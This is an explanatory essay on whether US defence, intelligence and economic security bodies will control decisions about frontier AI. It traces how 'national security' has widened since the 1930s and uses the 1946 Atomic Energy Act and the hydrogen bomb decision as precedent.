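# Who decides on advanced AI: national security institutions, private developers, and the changing meaning of national security

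## What the national security establishment is, and which decisions on AI are at stake

A country's national security establishment consists of its defence, intelligence and security bodies and the officials who direct them. In the United States, these include the Department of Defense, eighteen intelligence organizations, and the National Security Council, which advises the President. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Private companies have developed most of them and made most of the decisions about what to do with them. In 2026, American officials intervened in several of those decisions.

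The first question is whether defence, intelligence and related security institutions will come to decide how frontier AI is developed, released and used. The second is how AI may change what "national security" covers, and therefore what those institutions can claim as their responsibility. This section begins with the American institutions because most of the leading developers are American.

### The National Security Act of 1947 and the bodies that exist now

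The American national security establishment got its present shape just after the Second World War. The *National Security Act of 1947* put the Army, the Navy and a newly separate Air Force under a single civilian Secretary of Defense. The combined body was called the National Military Establishment until amendments in 1949 turned it into the Department of Defense. The act also created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to coordinate and evaluate intelligence, and denied it any police or internal-security functions. The National Security Archive's *National Security Act Turns 75* (2022) calls the statute the underpinning of the modern national security state.

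Congress placed the National Security Council above these bodies to advise the President on how domestic, foreign and military policies fit together. The council still has no power to decide anything by itself. By law, much of that power belongs to the President or to the heads of particular departments, who debate in the council. News reports that "the national security establishment" wants something make this easy to forget.

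The National Security Council's original members were the President, the Secretaries of State and Defense, the secretaries of the three armed services, and the chairman of a board for wartime mobilization. The U.S. Code's title *War and National Defense* now lists the President, the Vice President, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and the director of a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Energy joined in 2007 and the Treasury in 2017. The President may add others, and in January 2025 the White House memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* added the Attorney General, the Secretary of the Interior, the White House chief of staff and the National Security Advisor as members. Under that memorandum, the heads of the CIA and of national intelligence and the country's most senior military officer attend without a vote. The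 Secretary of Commerce is on neither list, though the National Security Advisor may ask any senior official to attend.

Half of the US intelligence organizations are in the defence department. *Members of the IC*, a directory from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists nine there, seven in other departments, including Energy, Justice, State and the Treasury, and two independent agencies, the CIA and ODNI itself. The most important of the defence agencies for AI is probably the National Security Agency (NSA), which dates from 1952. It collects foreign signals intelligence and protects American information systems, and is reputedly the country's largest employer of mathematicians. The NSA's director determines which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence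 Innovation and Security* (2026).

Official documents from 2026 often call the Department of Defense the Department of War. The Secretary of Defense has also been using "Secretary of War" as a secondary title, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.

### Where the establishment ends

This leaves open whether the Commerce and Treasury departments belong to the national security establishment. Congress gave the establishment an economic role from the start. The mobilization board of 1947 was to advise on manpower, strategic materials and even the relocation of industries. But most of the board's tasks concerned what the country would do "in time of war", and it ceased to exist in 1953. The powers that Commerce and Treasury officials hold today apply in peacetime to ordinary commercial deals.

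The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Review Bodies (Part I)* (2023) describes the main national security review bodies. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, leads in controlling exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It also publishes the Entity List of foreign parties that American firms may supply only under licence or not at all. The Treasury administers economic sanctions, which can shut a person or company out of nearly all of the American financial system. The Treasury Secretary also chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the President block them. Presidents had blocked seven such purchases by September 2023, including a bid for the chipmaker Qualcomm.

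The case for counting these departments rests partly on statute. In the export control law of 2018, which the U.S. Code places under the same title as the National Security Council, Congress assigned export controls to the Secretary of Commerce. It also declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. On that reading, a Commerce official who protects an American lead in AI is by definition doing security work. Intelligence staff also do economic work. Staff in ODNI's office for economic security and emerging technologies support trade negotiations and investment reviews, and assess information and services for Commerce. The Treasury has had its own intelligence office since 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community Establishment Provisions*.

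Commerce officials, however, answer for much besides security. The same export control law requires them to fully consider the effect on the economy before they act, a duty that pulls against caution and that few intelligence officers share. Some lawyers also think the security label is applied too broadly. Takiguchi (2026) argues that the US government has conflated economic with national security interests, and that Presidents now invoke security powers more often and with little judicial oversight. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, makes a related complaint about the Entity List, that Congress named specific threats but the scope of "national security" has kept expanding without clear justification. These are good reasons to worry about how officials use security powers, but weaker reasons to exclude Commerce and the Treasury from the national security establishment, since Takiguchi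 and Moloney both assume that economic officials hold and use those powers.

Officials reportedly disagree about who should shape AI policy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter, reported in June, from unnamed sources, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies reportedly thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. Executive Order 14409, signed a little over two weeks before the report, had given the Treasury Secretary a role in designing the review of new models, alongside the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, while Commerce was only to be consulted.

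The national security establishment has two workable definitions. The narrow one covers the National Security Council and its staff, the defence department, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security, and the officials who direct them. The wide one adds economic ministries when they act under security powers. It therefore includes a Commerce official who refuses an export licence on security grounds, but not one who compiles trade statistics.

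### The decisions about a single model

Controlling any frontier AI model involves at least seven decisions, and different people can make them.

1. Whether to train it. This includes how much computing power to spend and which abilities to aim for.
2. How to guard it. A trained model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model. Guarding it means deciding which staff can reach the weights and how hard to work at keeping foreign spies out.
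3. Whether to use it internally. A developer can set a model to work on its own code and research before outsiders know that the model exists. The usual term is internal deployment.
4. Whether to release it at all.
5. To whom. The choices run from the general public to a few chosen companies, or to customers in some countries and not others.
6. For which uses. Developers write terms that forbid certain uses, and a customer with enough weight may want those terms changed.
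7. When to stop. A developer can pause a training run, withdraw a model already on sale, or cut off one customer.

Unless a law or a contract provides otherwise, the developer makes all of these decisions. Governments tend to gain influence over some and not others, because the available legal tools were built for other purposes. Export controls affect who may have a model, and a purchase contract affects what the government itself may do with it. Neither gives officials much influence over whether the company trains a successor, or over how its own engineers use that successor in the months before the company announces it. Internal use is the easiest decision to overlook and may be among the more important ones, since rules that take effect at release don't cover a model that stays inside the company.

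### Degrees of control

A security body can also have different degrees of influence over a decision. It may be informed, be consulted, hold a veto, give orders, or own the project outright.

Suppose a fictional company, Norwell, plans to release a new model on 1 May, and its tests show the model is very good at finding flaws in software. If the NSA has only a right to be informed, Norwell sends it the test results and the release date. The agency can warn hospitals and power companies to patch their systems, but the release goes ahead. If Norwell must consult the agency, NSA staff try the model for two weeks and ask Norwell to keep the flaw-finding ability from the general public. Norwell must listen but may decline. If the agency has a veto, it can stop the release until it is satisfied, but it cannot make Norwell release anything or build something different. If the agency can give orders,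 it can tell Norwell to supply the model on 10 April to forty power companies and nobody else. If the state owns Norwell, there is no outside company to overrule, and officials will have decided whether to build the model long before, when they approved the budget.

Being informed, holding a veto and owning a company are uneven steps in control over AI. A veto can only block decisions, so a body that holds one can slow a technology down but can't steer it. Being informed can be very useful to an intelligence agency, because it learns what a model can do before its adversaries do. Owning one company gives no control over the others.

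Formal powers can also give a misleading picture of who decides. A company that "voluntarily" consults an agency knows that the government could, for example, restrict its exports or stop buying from it. Axios described American practice in mid-2026 as a "shadow AI policy" of voluntary frameworks and interventions in single companies, with few published rules. In such a system, a request may work as a veto, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company agreed with officials or gave in to them. It helps to record the legal power and the outcome separately, and to look for cases where a company refused and what happened next.

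### Why AI is unlike most military technology

The officials of 1947 assumed that the armed forces would direct the research they depended on. The Act created a Research and Development Board, with a civilian chairman and two members from each service, to prepare "a complete and integrated program of research and development for military purposes". Private firms often did the work, but a firm that builds a fighter aircraft follows the military's specification, has almost no other buyer, and transfers ownership of the finished aircraft to the air force.

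Frontier AI reverses most of this, because companies choose what to build and pay for it with private investment and commercial sales. The same model that drafts contracts and answers schoolchildren's questions can write software, look for weaknesses in a network or summarize intercepted messages. A restriction aimed at a military use can therefore affect millions of civilian users, and delaying a model loses commercial sales, unlike delaying a missile. Governments usually buy only access to a model, while the developer keeps the weights, sets the terms of use and replaces the model with a newer one every few months.

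This situation has some precedent. Export officials have dealt with dual-use goods for decades, and computer chips and encryption software also came from commercial firms with civilian customers. Advanced AI is unusual because security agencies regard it as dangerous in the wrong hands, want it for themselves, and can get the best versions only from suppliers that don't need their money to survive. How far this favours the companies is debatable, since they are still subject to the government's laws and the government can make a dispute very damaging for them.

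### How the definition changes the answer

Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter in June 2026 imposing export controls on the AI developer Anthropic, and that the dispute ended with the company taking down its Fable and Mythos models for everyone. Whether this counts as a decision by the national security establishment depends on the definition. Lutnick is a member of the establishment under the wide definition, but under the narrow one he is a trade official outside it.

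The narrow definition can exclude a real transfer of power because the body that authorized it falls outside the definition. The wide definition can make the question trivial, because if any ministry that cites security counts as part of the establishment, then so does nearly every state body that controls AI. The only question left is whether the state will control AI at all. The sensible course is to name the body that acted, and the power it used, before applying either definition.

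The choice of definition also connects the two questions. If officials come to treat electricity supply, jobs or the health of the banking system as matters of national security because of what AI might do to them, the ministries responsible for them would acquire security powers. The establishment in the wide sense would then grow without any general or intelligence officer gaining authority over an AI model.

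## How the meaning of national security has widened since the 1930s

American presidents rarely spoke of "national security" before the late 1930s. Bunk's *The Strange Career of National Security* reports that the historian Andrew Preston counted four public uses by sitting presidents between 1918 and 1931. Planners and politicians talked instead about "national defense", meaning war. Since then, US officials have cited national security to put tariffs on steel and to press a Chinese company to sell a dating app. Legislators have granted large powers on national security grounds and often left the term undefined, so a change in how officials understand it can give them new authority without a new law.

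### Roosevelt's new vocabulary

Preston's *Total Defense* (2025) places the change in Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, mainly between 1937 and 1942. For much of its history, the United States had what the historian C. Vann Woodward called "free security": two oceans protected it, so it could spend little on its armed forces. By the late 1930s, Roosevelt wanted Americans to care about wars in China and Europe that posed no immediate danger to American soil, and the word "defense" did not describe that concern.

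Roosevelt drew on the New Deal, his programme against the Depression, which treated unemployment and old age as risks that a whole society could insure itself against. In a speech in Chicago in 1937, he applied the same thinking to foreign policy. He compared aggression to an epidemic that needed a quarantine, and said that since the country could not insure itself against the effects of war, it had to "minimize our risk". He did not use the words "national security" in the speech, but over the next four years he used them nearly as often as all earlier presidents combined, according to a count by Preston quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books.

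Roosevelt also changed what the country was supposed to protect. In his 1939 State of the Union address he said that people must sometimes defend more than their homes, and named "the tenets of faith and humanity" that underlie their churches, governments and civilization. An enemy can threaten those without coming near the American coast. After the war, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, held that Soviet aggression against any nation made the United States less safe. The Claremont reviewer complains that the concept of national security has never had a limiting principle.

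The same reviewer thinks Preston gives the New Deal too much credit. The reviewer argues that any president would have needed new words for dangers short of invasion, because ships and weapons had improved and American firms depended on foreign markets. This is a fair objection to Preston's account of the cause, but it doesn't affect his history of the phrase.

Another historian, Peter Roady, challenges the idea of widening more directly. His *The Contest Over National Security* (2024) describes how the term's meaning narrowed. Case (2025) reviews both historians' books in *How to Tell a National Security Story*. In Roady's account, Roosevelt's "security" originally included economic security for every American, and conservative business leaders campaigned to remove that part. The National Association of Manufacturers ran radio broadcasts and opinion polls, and mailed free lesson plans to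 public school teachers. Case finds it unclear how much any of this moved Congress. In the University of Utah's *National security and how it got that way*, Roady mentions a simpler cause, which is that most Americans were no longer struggling after the war.

Preston and Roady can both be right, because between 1937 and 1947 Americans came to look for threats across most of the world but narrowed the kinds they counted to mostly military ones.

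### Wolfers on an ambiguous phrase

Five years after the National Security Act, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that the term "national security" let people put an attractive name on any policy they favoured. He cited the debates on the St. Lawrence Seaway, a plainly commercial shipping route. Supporters stressed its value for defence in wartime, and some opponents replied that an enemy could attack it.

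Wolfers distinguished objective security, "the absence of threats to acquired values", from subjective security, "the absence of fear that such values will be attacked". A country's fear may not match the threat it faces. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees because it considered itself exceptionally exposed, while other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment. Nobody could supply one, because the chance of a future attack is always a matter of judgement. Only hindsight can show who was right, and not always, so an official who warns of a threat usually can't be proved wrong at the time.

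Wolfers complained that the phrase "national security" leaves out most of what a decision needs, though he did not conclude that it was meaningless. Someone has to choose which values to protect, how much protection is enough, and what means to use. More security means less of something else, such as welfare spending or liberty, and at some point the gain no longer justifies the loss. A country that arms itself heavily may also frighten its neighbours into arming, and end up no safer. On this view, a minister who asks for a measure "for national security" has said very little until he specifies how much security he wants and what he would give up for it.

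### Ullman's redefinition, and his retreat from it

By the 1980s some scholars thought the military reading had become too narrow. Florini and Simmons (1998), in *New Security Thinking*, credit a 1983 article by the political scientist Richard Ullman with bringing the broader view to mainstream analysts. Ullman counted an action or a sequence of events as a threat to national security if it met either of two conditions:

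- it threatened to make life drastically worse for a state's inhabitants "over a relatively brief span of time"; or
- it threatened to narrow significantly the range of policy choices open to the government, or to people, groups and companies within the state.

Ullman's definition doesn't require an enemy or a weapon. He was thinking of scarce resources, fast-growing cities in poor countries and pressure to migrate. His first condition would also cover a pandemic or a sudden collapse in employment, whether caused by AI or something else. The second condition is even broader. A foreign supplier could meet it by no longer selling a vital component, because that would narrow the choices of every firm that used it.

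The argument for a broad definition was largely about which dangers should get government money and attention. As Florini and Simmons observe, people often use "security" to mean whatever deserves the state's time and budget. If only military dangers count as security threats, governments may neglect others that could kill as many people.

Critics answered that if "national security" covers every serious problem, it no longer distinguishes any of them. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, warned in 1991 that adding poverty, AIDS and environmental damage would destroy the intellectual coherence of security studies. Baldwin argued that without clear concepts, scholars talk past each other and policy-makers struggle to tell one option from another. Ullman came to agree with much of this. In 1995 he wrote that if "national security" covered all urgent threats, people would soon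 need a new term for the danger from foreign armies. He thought that using the label for problems a state's "organs of violence" could not help solve accomplished nothing except obfuscation.

His later test is useful, and it is stricter than current practice because it covers the remedy as well as the danger. Soldiers can do little about a shortage of factory capacity, so most of what governments now call economic security would fail the test.

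### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde studied what people achieve by using the word "security" rather than what security really is. They described a process called securitization, in which someone presents an issue as an existential threat and, if the audience accepts this, the issue is handled outside ordinary political rules. Roosevelt's campaign of 1937 to 1941 fits this pattern fairly well.

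The process starts with a speaker, usually someone whose position lends weight to a warning, in this case President Roosevelt. The speaker claims that something, such as a state, an economy or a way of life, is in danger and may not survive unless the country acts soon. Roosevelt named American churches, government and civilization. The claim is only an attempt, because its success depends on an audience, the people whose consent or tolerance the speaker needs.

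Roosevelt did not persuade Congress or the voters at first. The Chicago speech had little effect, and Congress kept its ban on selling arms to countries at war for another two years. Opinion shifted after Germany defeated France in June 1940. That September Congress introduced the first peacetime draft, and Roosevelt gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on military bases, without asking Congress for approval.

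These were the exceptional measures that make up the last step in the scheme, though the draft is a doubtful example because Congress passed it as an ordinary law. The destroyer transfer fits better because a President made a major military commitment on his own authority, and the public mostly let him.

Securitization theory has a large, deliberate gap, in that it does not assess whether a threat is real. It leaves out Wolfers's objective sense of security, so it treats a justified alarm the same as a false one. Roosevelt's warnings had some basis, since Germany did declare war on the United States in December 1941, but the theory does not take this into account. It helps to trace how a speaker gained power over a decision, but it provides no way to judge whether the speaker should have had that power.

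Officials also declare a threat and seek the public's acceptance less often than the scheme might suggest. Once a legislature has set up a body with security powers, its officials need not persuade the public case by case. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde recognized this and called such securitization institutionalized. Most economic security policy is of this kind.

### Economic security in trade and investment

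During the Cold War, governments already used sanctions, aid and export controls for security purposes, but nearly always against a rival state. *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* (Heath, 2020) describes how this focus on rival states weakened after 1989. With the Soviet threat gone, defence agencies embraced open-ended ideas of security to protect their budgets, while health and environmental campaigners saw a chance to present their own causes as security issues. Both American parties also took a broader view of security, and the Clinton administration even presented China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a security measure. Less than twenty years later, in the defence act for 2019, Congress declared long-term competition with China a national security priority.

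The list of dangers treated as national security threats grew first. US presidents have declared national emergencies over drug trafficking, corruption, human rights violations and hacking, and have used them to impose sanctions. Many of these dangers have no foreseeable end, so the emergencies have none either. A 2009 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that states' security strategies also covered pandemics, natural disasters, energy supply and migration. China's 2015 national security law extends to culture and technology.

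As the meaning of national security widened, governments came to treat more kinds of business as sensitive. Reviews of foreign investment once centred on arms makers, but in various countries they now cover telecommunications, water, food, health services and the media. In 2018 Congress extended the American review to deals involving critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. US officials worried, for example, that the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr could use its user data for blackmail. Heath cites concerns that nearly every online business may now have some security implication.

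By the late 2010s Washington had adopted the slogan "economic security is national security", which Lawfare describes as the mantra behind a wide range of measures to protect American technology and manufacturing. Roosevelt had used "economic security" to refer to whether families had work and savings, but in the slogan it refers to which country leads in a technology and who controls the supply of parts.

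Heath's central argument is that honest but novel security claims are harder to deal with than dishonest ones. A government that calls ordinary protectionism "security" can at least be exposed. But if a state sincerely regards climate change as a threat to its existence and restricts trade in fossil fuels, its partners have no agreed standard for calling that an abuse. Cohen (2020), in *Nations and Markets*, traces the difficulty to the way lawyers treat "economic" and "national security" as two kinds of activity, each with its own rules, although neither term has a self-evident meaning.

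### How far courts defer

World trade rules have contained a security exception since 1947. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear material or military supply, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The words "it considers" appear to let each state judge its own case. The clause came from a parallel charter, and when that charter was being drafted, a Dutch delegate feared "a very big loophole". The Norwegian chairman replied that only the atmosphere among members would prevent abuse.

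For decades, the only check on the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was members' own restraint. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls in 1949, the other members overwhelmingly refused to investigate. The first panel ruling on the exception came about seventy years later, in 2019, after Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods in transit. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Beyond that, it asked only whether Russia had acted in good faith and whether the limits were a plausible response to the emergency, and it ruled in Russia's favor.

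In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that US tariffs on steel and aluminium were not a response to an emergency in international relations. The US government rejected the rulings and said it would not cede decisions about its national security to the WTO.

American judges have also been reluctant to second-guess a President on security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), opponents of a ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries cited Donald Trump's own statements to argue that security was a pretext. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because it could plausibly serve a security purpose. Companies have done somewhat better on procedure. Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm, sued after President Obama ordered it to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In 2014 an appeals court held that the government had to show the firm the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court would not review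 the President's judgement of the threat, and Heath notes that the court doubted a fairer process would have changed the result.

### Cases where the scope narrowed

Governments don't always win acceptance for a wide reading of national security. In 1975 Sweden restricted imports of boots and other footwear, arguing that it needed to be able to make its own in an emergency. Few trading partners were probably convinced. Sweden dropped the restriction within a few years, before anyone had formally requested a ruling, and lawyers now commonly cite the case as a clear abuse of the exception.

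Judges have sometimes decided for themselves what counts as national security, usually where a treaty lacks the words "it considers". In *C.G. and Others v. Bulgaria* (2008), an expulsion case, the European Court of Human Rights held that drug trafficking was not a matter of national security. Two arbitration tribunals reached a similar result after India cancelled a satellite contract, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence and many social purposes. The tribunals accepted that military and paramilitary use could count as essential security, but excluded railways, crop forecasting, telemedicine and disaster warnings. One of them found that even the military justification failed on the facts.

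Heath is uneasy about the Indian rulings because many governments now treat disaster response as a security matter, and judges who apply a military definition may override a state's considered priorities. Other tribunals have read security more broadly. Foreign investors sued Argentina after it restricted bank withdrawals and ended the peso's link to the dollar during its 2001–2002 crisis. Only two of six tribunals accepted its security defence, but nearly all agreed that an economic collapse could in principle threaten essential security.

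Elections can narrow the meaning of national security faster than courts can. The Obama administration's 2015 security strategy listed climate change as a threat to the country. The Trump administration's 2017 strategy kept economic issues, infectious disease, cyberattacks and transnational crime, but dropped climate change.

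## Atomic energy after 1945, when the state owned the whole field

Atomic energy is the most commonly cited precedent for state control of AI, and it is an extreme one. From 1946 to 1954 the US government owned all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. No company could own a nuclear power station or hold a patent on a weapon. Officials justified this on grounds of national security, which the law called "the common defense and security" and which was understood after the war in mainly military terms.

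### From the Army to a civilian commission

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, belonged to the US Army. General Leslie Groves ran it in secret, with private firms and universities as contractors. The War Department began planning for the post-war period in 1944, and in October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill based on its work. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, recounts that the bill's supporters hoped Congress would pass it quickly.

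Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, researchers in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium works in Tennessee, believed it would keep the military in charge of nuclear research in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that scientists were lobbying Congress and the press, and that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The House Military Affairs Committee began to rewrite the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed it in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre. President Truman then withdrew his support.

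Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. In December he introduced a bill of his own. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected that the bill's security was weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that it called for full-time commissioners, since he thought more eminent people would agree to serve part-time.

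| | May-Johnson bill (October 1945) | McMahon bill (December 1945) | Act as passed (August 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Military officers | Could sit on the commission or run the agency | No formal say over the commission | An officer heads the weapons division; a military committee can appeal to the President |
| Secrecy | Strict security rules, with up to ten years in prison | Basic science open, technical details controlled | Data on weapons, fissile material and nuclear power secret unless released, with penalties up to death |
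| Ownership | Government control of materials and plants, with wide powers over private research | State ownership of fissile material and the plants that make it | State ownership of fissile material and the plants that make it |

State ownership was the least disputed issue. Mazuzan and Walker find it ironic that some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had fought big government all their careers, championed a state monopoly. The scientists' campaign strongly influenced who would run the monopoly but had very little effect on whether there would be one.

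The scientists lost ground on secrecy. In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, and McMahon's committee turned a section on spreading information into one on controlling it. The final penalties were harsher than the ones that had caused the protests. Anyone who passed on atomic secrets to injure the United States could be executed.

The spy scare also helped Vandenberg win the military a formal role, though his delaying tactics had earlier suited the scientists. He proposed a military board that could review any matter it thought relevant to the common defence and security. Scientists protested that this would restore military control under another name. The senators kept the board, which became the Military Liaison Committee, but confined it to "military applications" of atomic energy. The committee itself judged which matters had military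 applications, so this limit was looser than it sounds.

### What the commission owned and what it kept secret

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the President chose and the Senate confirmed. Owners of fissile material lost title to it and received compensation. The commission could supply small amounts to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a weapon. Mining companies could own uranium ore, but needed a licence to sell or export it once mined. Patents useful only for weapons or for making fissile material became void, and inventors had to report any such invention.

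The rule on information was stranger, because "restricted data" is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. If a chemist at a private university had worked out a cheaper way to enrich uranium, using his own money and without seeing any government papers, his notes would have been restricted data before any official knew of them.

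The act also banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards existed. This strained relations with Britain, which had contributed scientists and research to the wartime project and was now excluded.

The state owned the field, but contractors did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, Union Carbide ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Mazuzan and Walker argue that the Atomic Energy Commission had no workable alternative when it took over at the end of 1946, because the engineers and technicians worked for the contractors and hiring them directly would have risked long delays.

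### Civilian control in practice

The act gave the President the final say. Each year he decided how much fissile material would be made and whether weapons production could continue. The commission had to inform and consult the Military Liaison Committee, which had no veto. If the committee objected, it could complain to the Secretary of War or the Navy, and a secretary who agreed could take the matter to the President. Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission, with nine members from each chamber and a right to know what the commission was doing.

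Civilians ran the programme, but its purpose remained largely military. The commission's main task was to make the fissile material and weapons the armed forces required, and it put off major work on civilian uses until the weapons programme was secure. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, had run a public electricity and flood-control authority in Tennessee. He told an audience in Detroit in 1947 that atomic power was still far in the future.

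Custody of the bombs was the clearest test of civilian control. The commission held them unless the President ordered their transfer, and in 1948 Truman refused the military's request to take them over. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon but still needed the President's direct or delegated authority to use them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Presidents transferred the weapons under the power the original law had given them, and Congress barely changed the section on custody when it revised the law in 1954.

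### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and the weapon's power had no technical limit because designers could keep adding more of it. Estimates of its power ran from 100 to 1,000 times that of existing bombs.

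The commission usually decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Department of Defense. This time it first asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine civilian scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee's report (1949) called for studies of how to make more fissile material and for greater efforts on battlefield atomic weapons. It gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight would endorse an all-out effort to build it.

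Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the weapon should never be produced and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon just as strongly, but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

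The commission split three to two, and Lilienthal's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), sets out both sides' views. Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike recommended against building the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the Defense Department's agreement. Dean made probably the best argument for the bomb, which was that a public promise not to build it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, alarm friends in Western Europe and change no minds in the Kremlin. Lilienthal replied that the Super would add little to the damage the United States could already inflict. His idea of strength included economic recovery in Europe and the work of the United Nations, and he thought the weapon would set those back.

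Pressure for the bomb grew through November. Strauss's own *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) urged work at the highest priority, arguing in part that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon for moral reasons. McMahon, who had done more than anyone in Congress to put civilians in charge, was preparing the Joint Committee to act in favour of the bomb. A government memorandum that the State Department later published argued that the military advantages decisively outweighed any moral objections, and that the decision should stay secret.

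Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 he accepted its advice, overruling both the advisory panel and the majority of the commission. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) based the decision on his duty as Commander in Chief to see that the country could defend itself. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he ordered the commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work jointly. This gave the department a share in a decision on which the commission had previously only had to consult it. Acting Defense Secretary Foster later cited this arrangement in a memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, asking for the programme to be re-examined.

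Sixteen people had a formal part in the decision: eight advisers, five commissioners, two cabinet secretaries and Truman. The commissioners had told Truman that public discussion was inescapable and desirable, but most of it came after the announcement. The Federation of American Scientists called for a new high-level commission on atomic policy five days after the decision. On 31 January, the same day he decided to go ahead with the bomb, Truman also ordered a general review of American strategy, which produced *NSC 68* (1950). The paper recommending the review had raised the question of whether going ahead would prejudge the larger questions. Given the timing, it is hard to see how the review could have informed the decision.

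It is still arguable whether he chose correctly. The physicist Herbert York, who later directed a weapons laboratory, judges in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers were basically right. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which suggests that Dean and Strauss were right about Soviet abilities, though not necessarily about what the Soviets would have done if the Americans had held back.

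In 1954 the commission, by then under Strauss, withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance over his advice. At the hearing, a government lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed the whole programme or only a crash effort, an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. A body that controls access to secret information also controls which experts can take part in the debate, and this power may have mattered as much as ownership of the plants.

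### Why Congress let private firms in

In June 1950, a few months after he resigned, Lilienthal complained in *Collier's* magazine that no Soviet industry was more completely state-owned than the American atomic energy industry. Business was becoming interested too. That summer, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto offered to have the firm build reactors at its own expense and sell the plutonium to the government and the electricity to everyone else. From 1951, the commission let several groups of companies study its secret reactor data.

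Private industry was more interested in atomic power than willing to invest in it. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission had to pay for the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, because even this fairly modest plant of sixty megawatts cost more than companies would risk. The need for electricity was not pressing either. A presidential commission had warned in 1952 that the world might run short of fossil fuels as early as 1975, but American supplies were still plentiful.

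Mazuzan and Walker attribute the urgency largely to foreign policy. Britain was making progress with civilian reactors, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union might be the first to offer them to countries short of energy. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an international agency to distribute nuclear material for peaceful use, and two months later he asked Congress to open the field at home. The government now wanted to loosen its monopoly partly for the sake of national security, which was also why it had created the monopoly.

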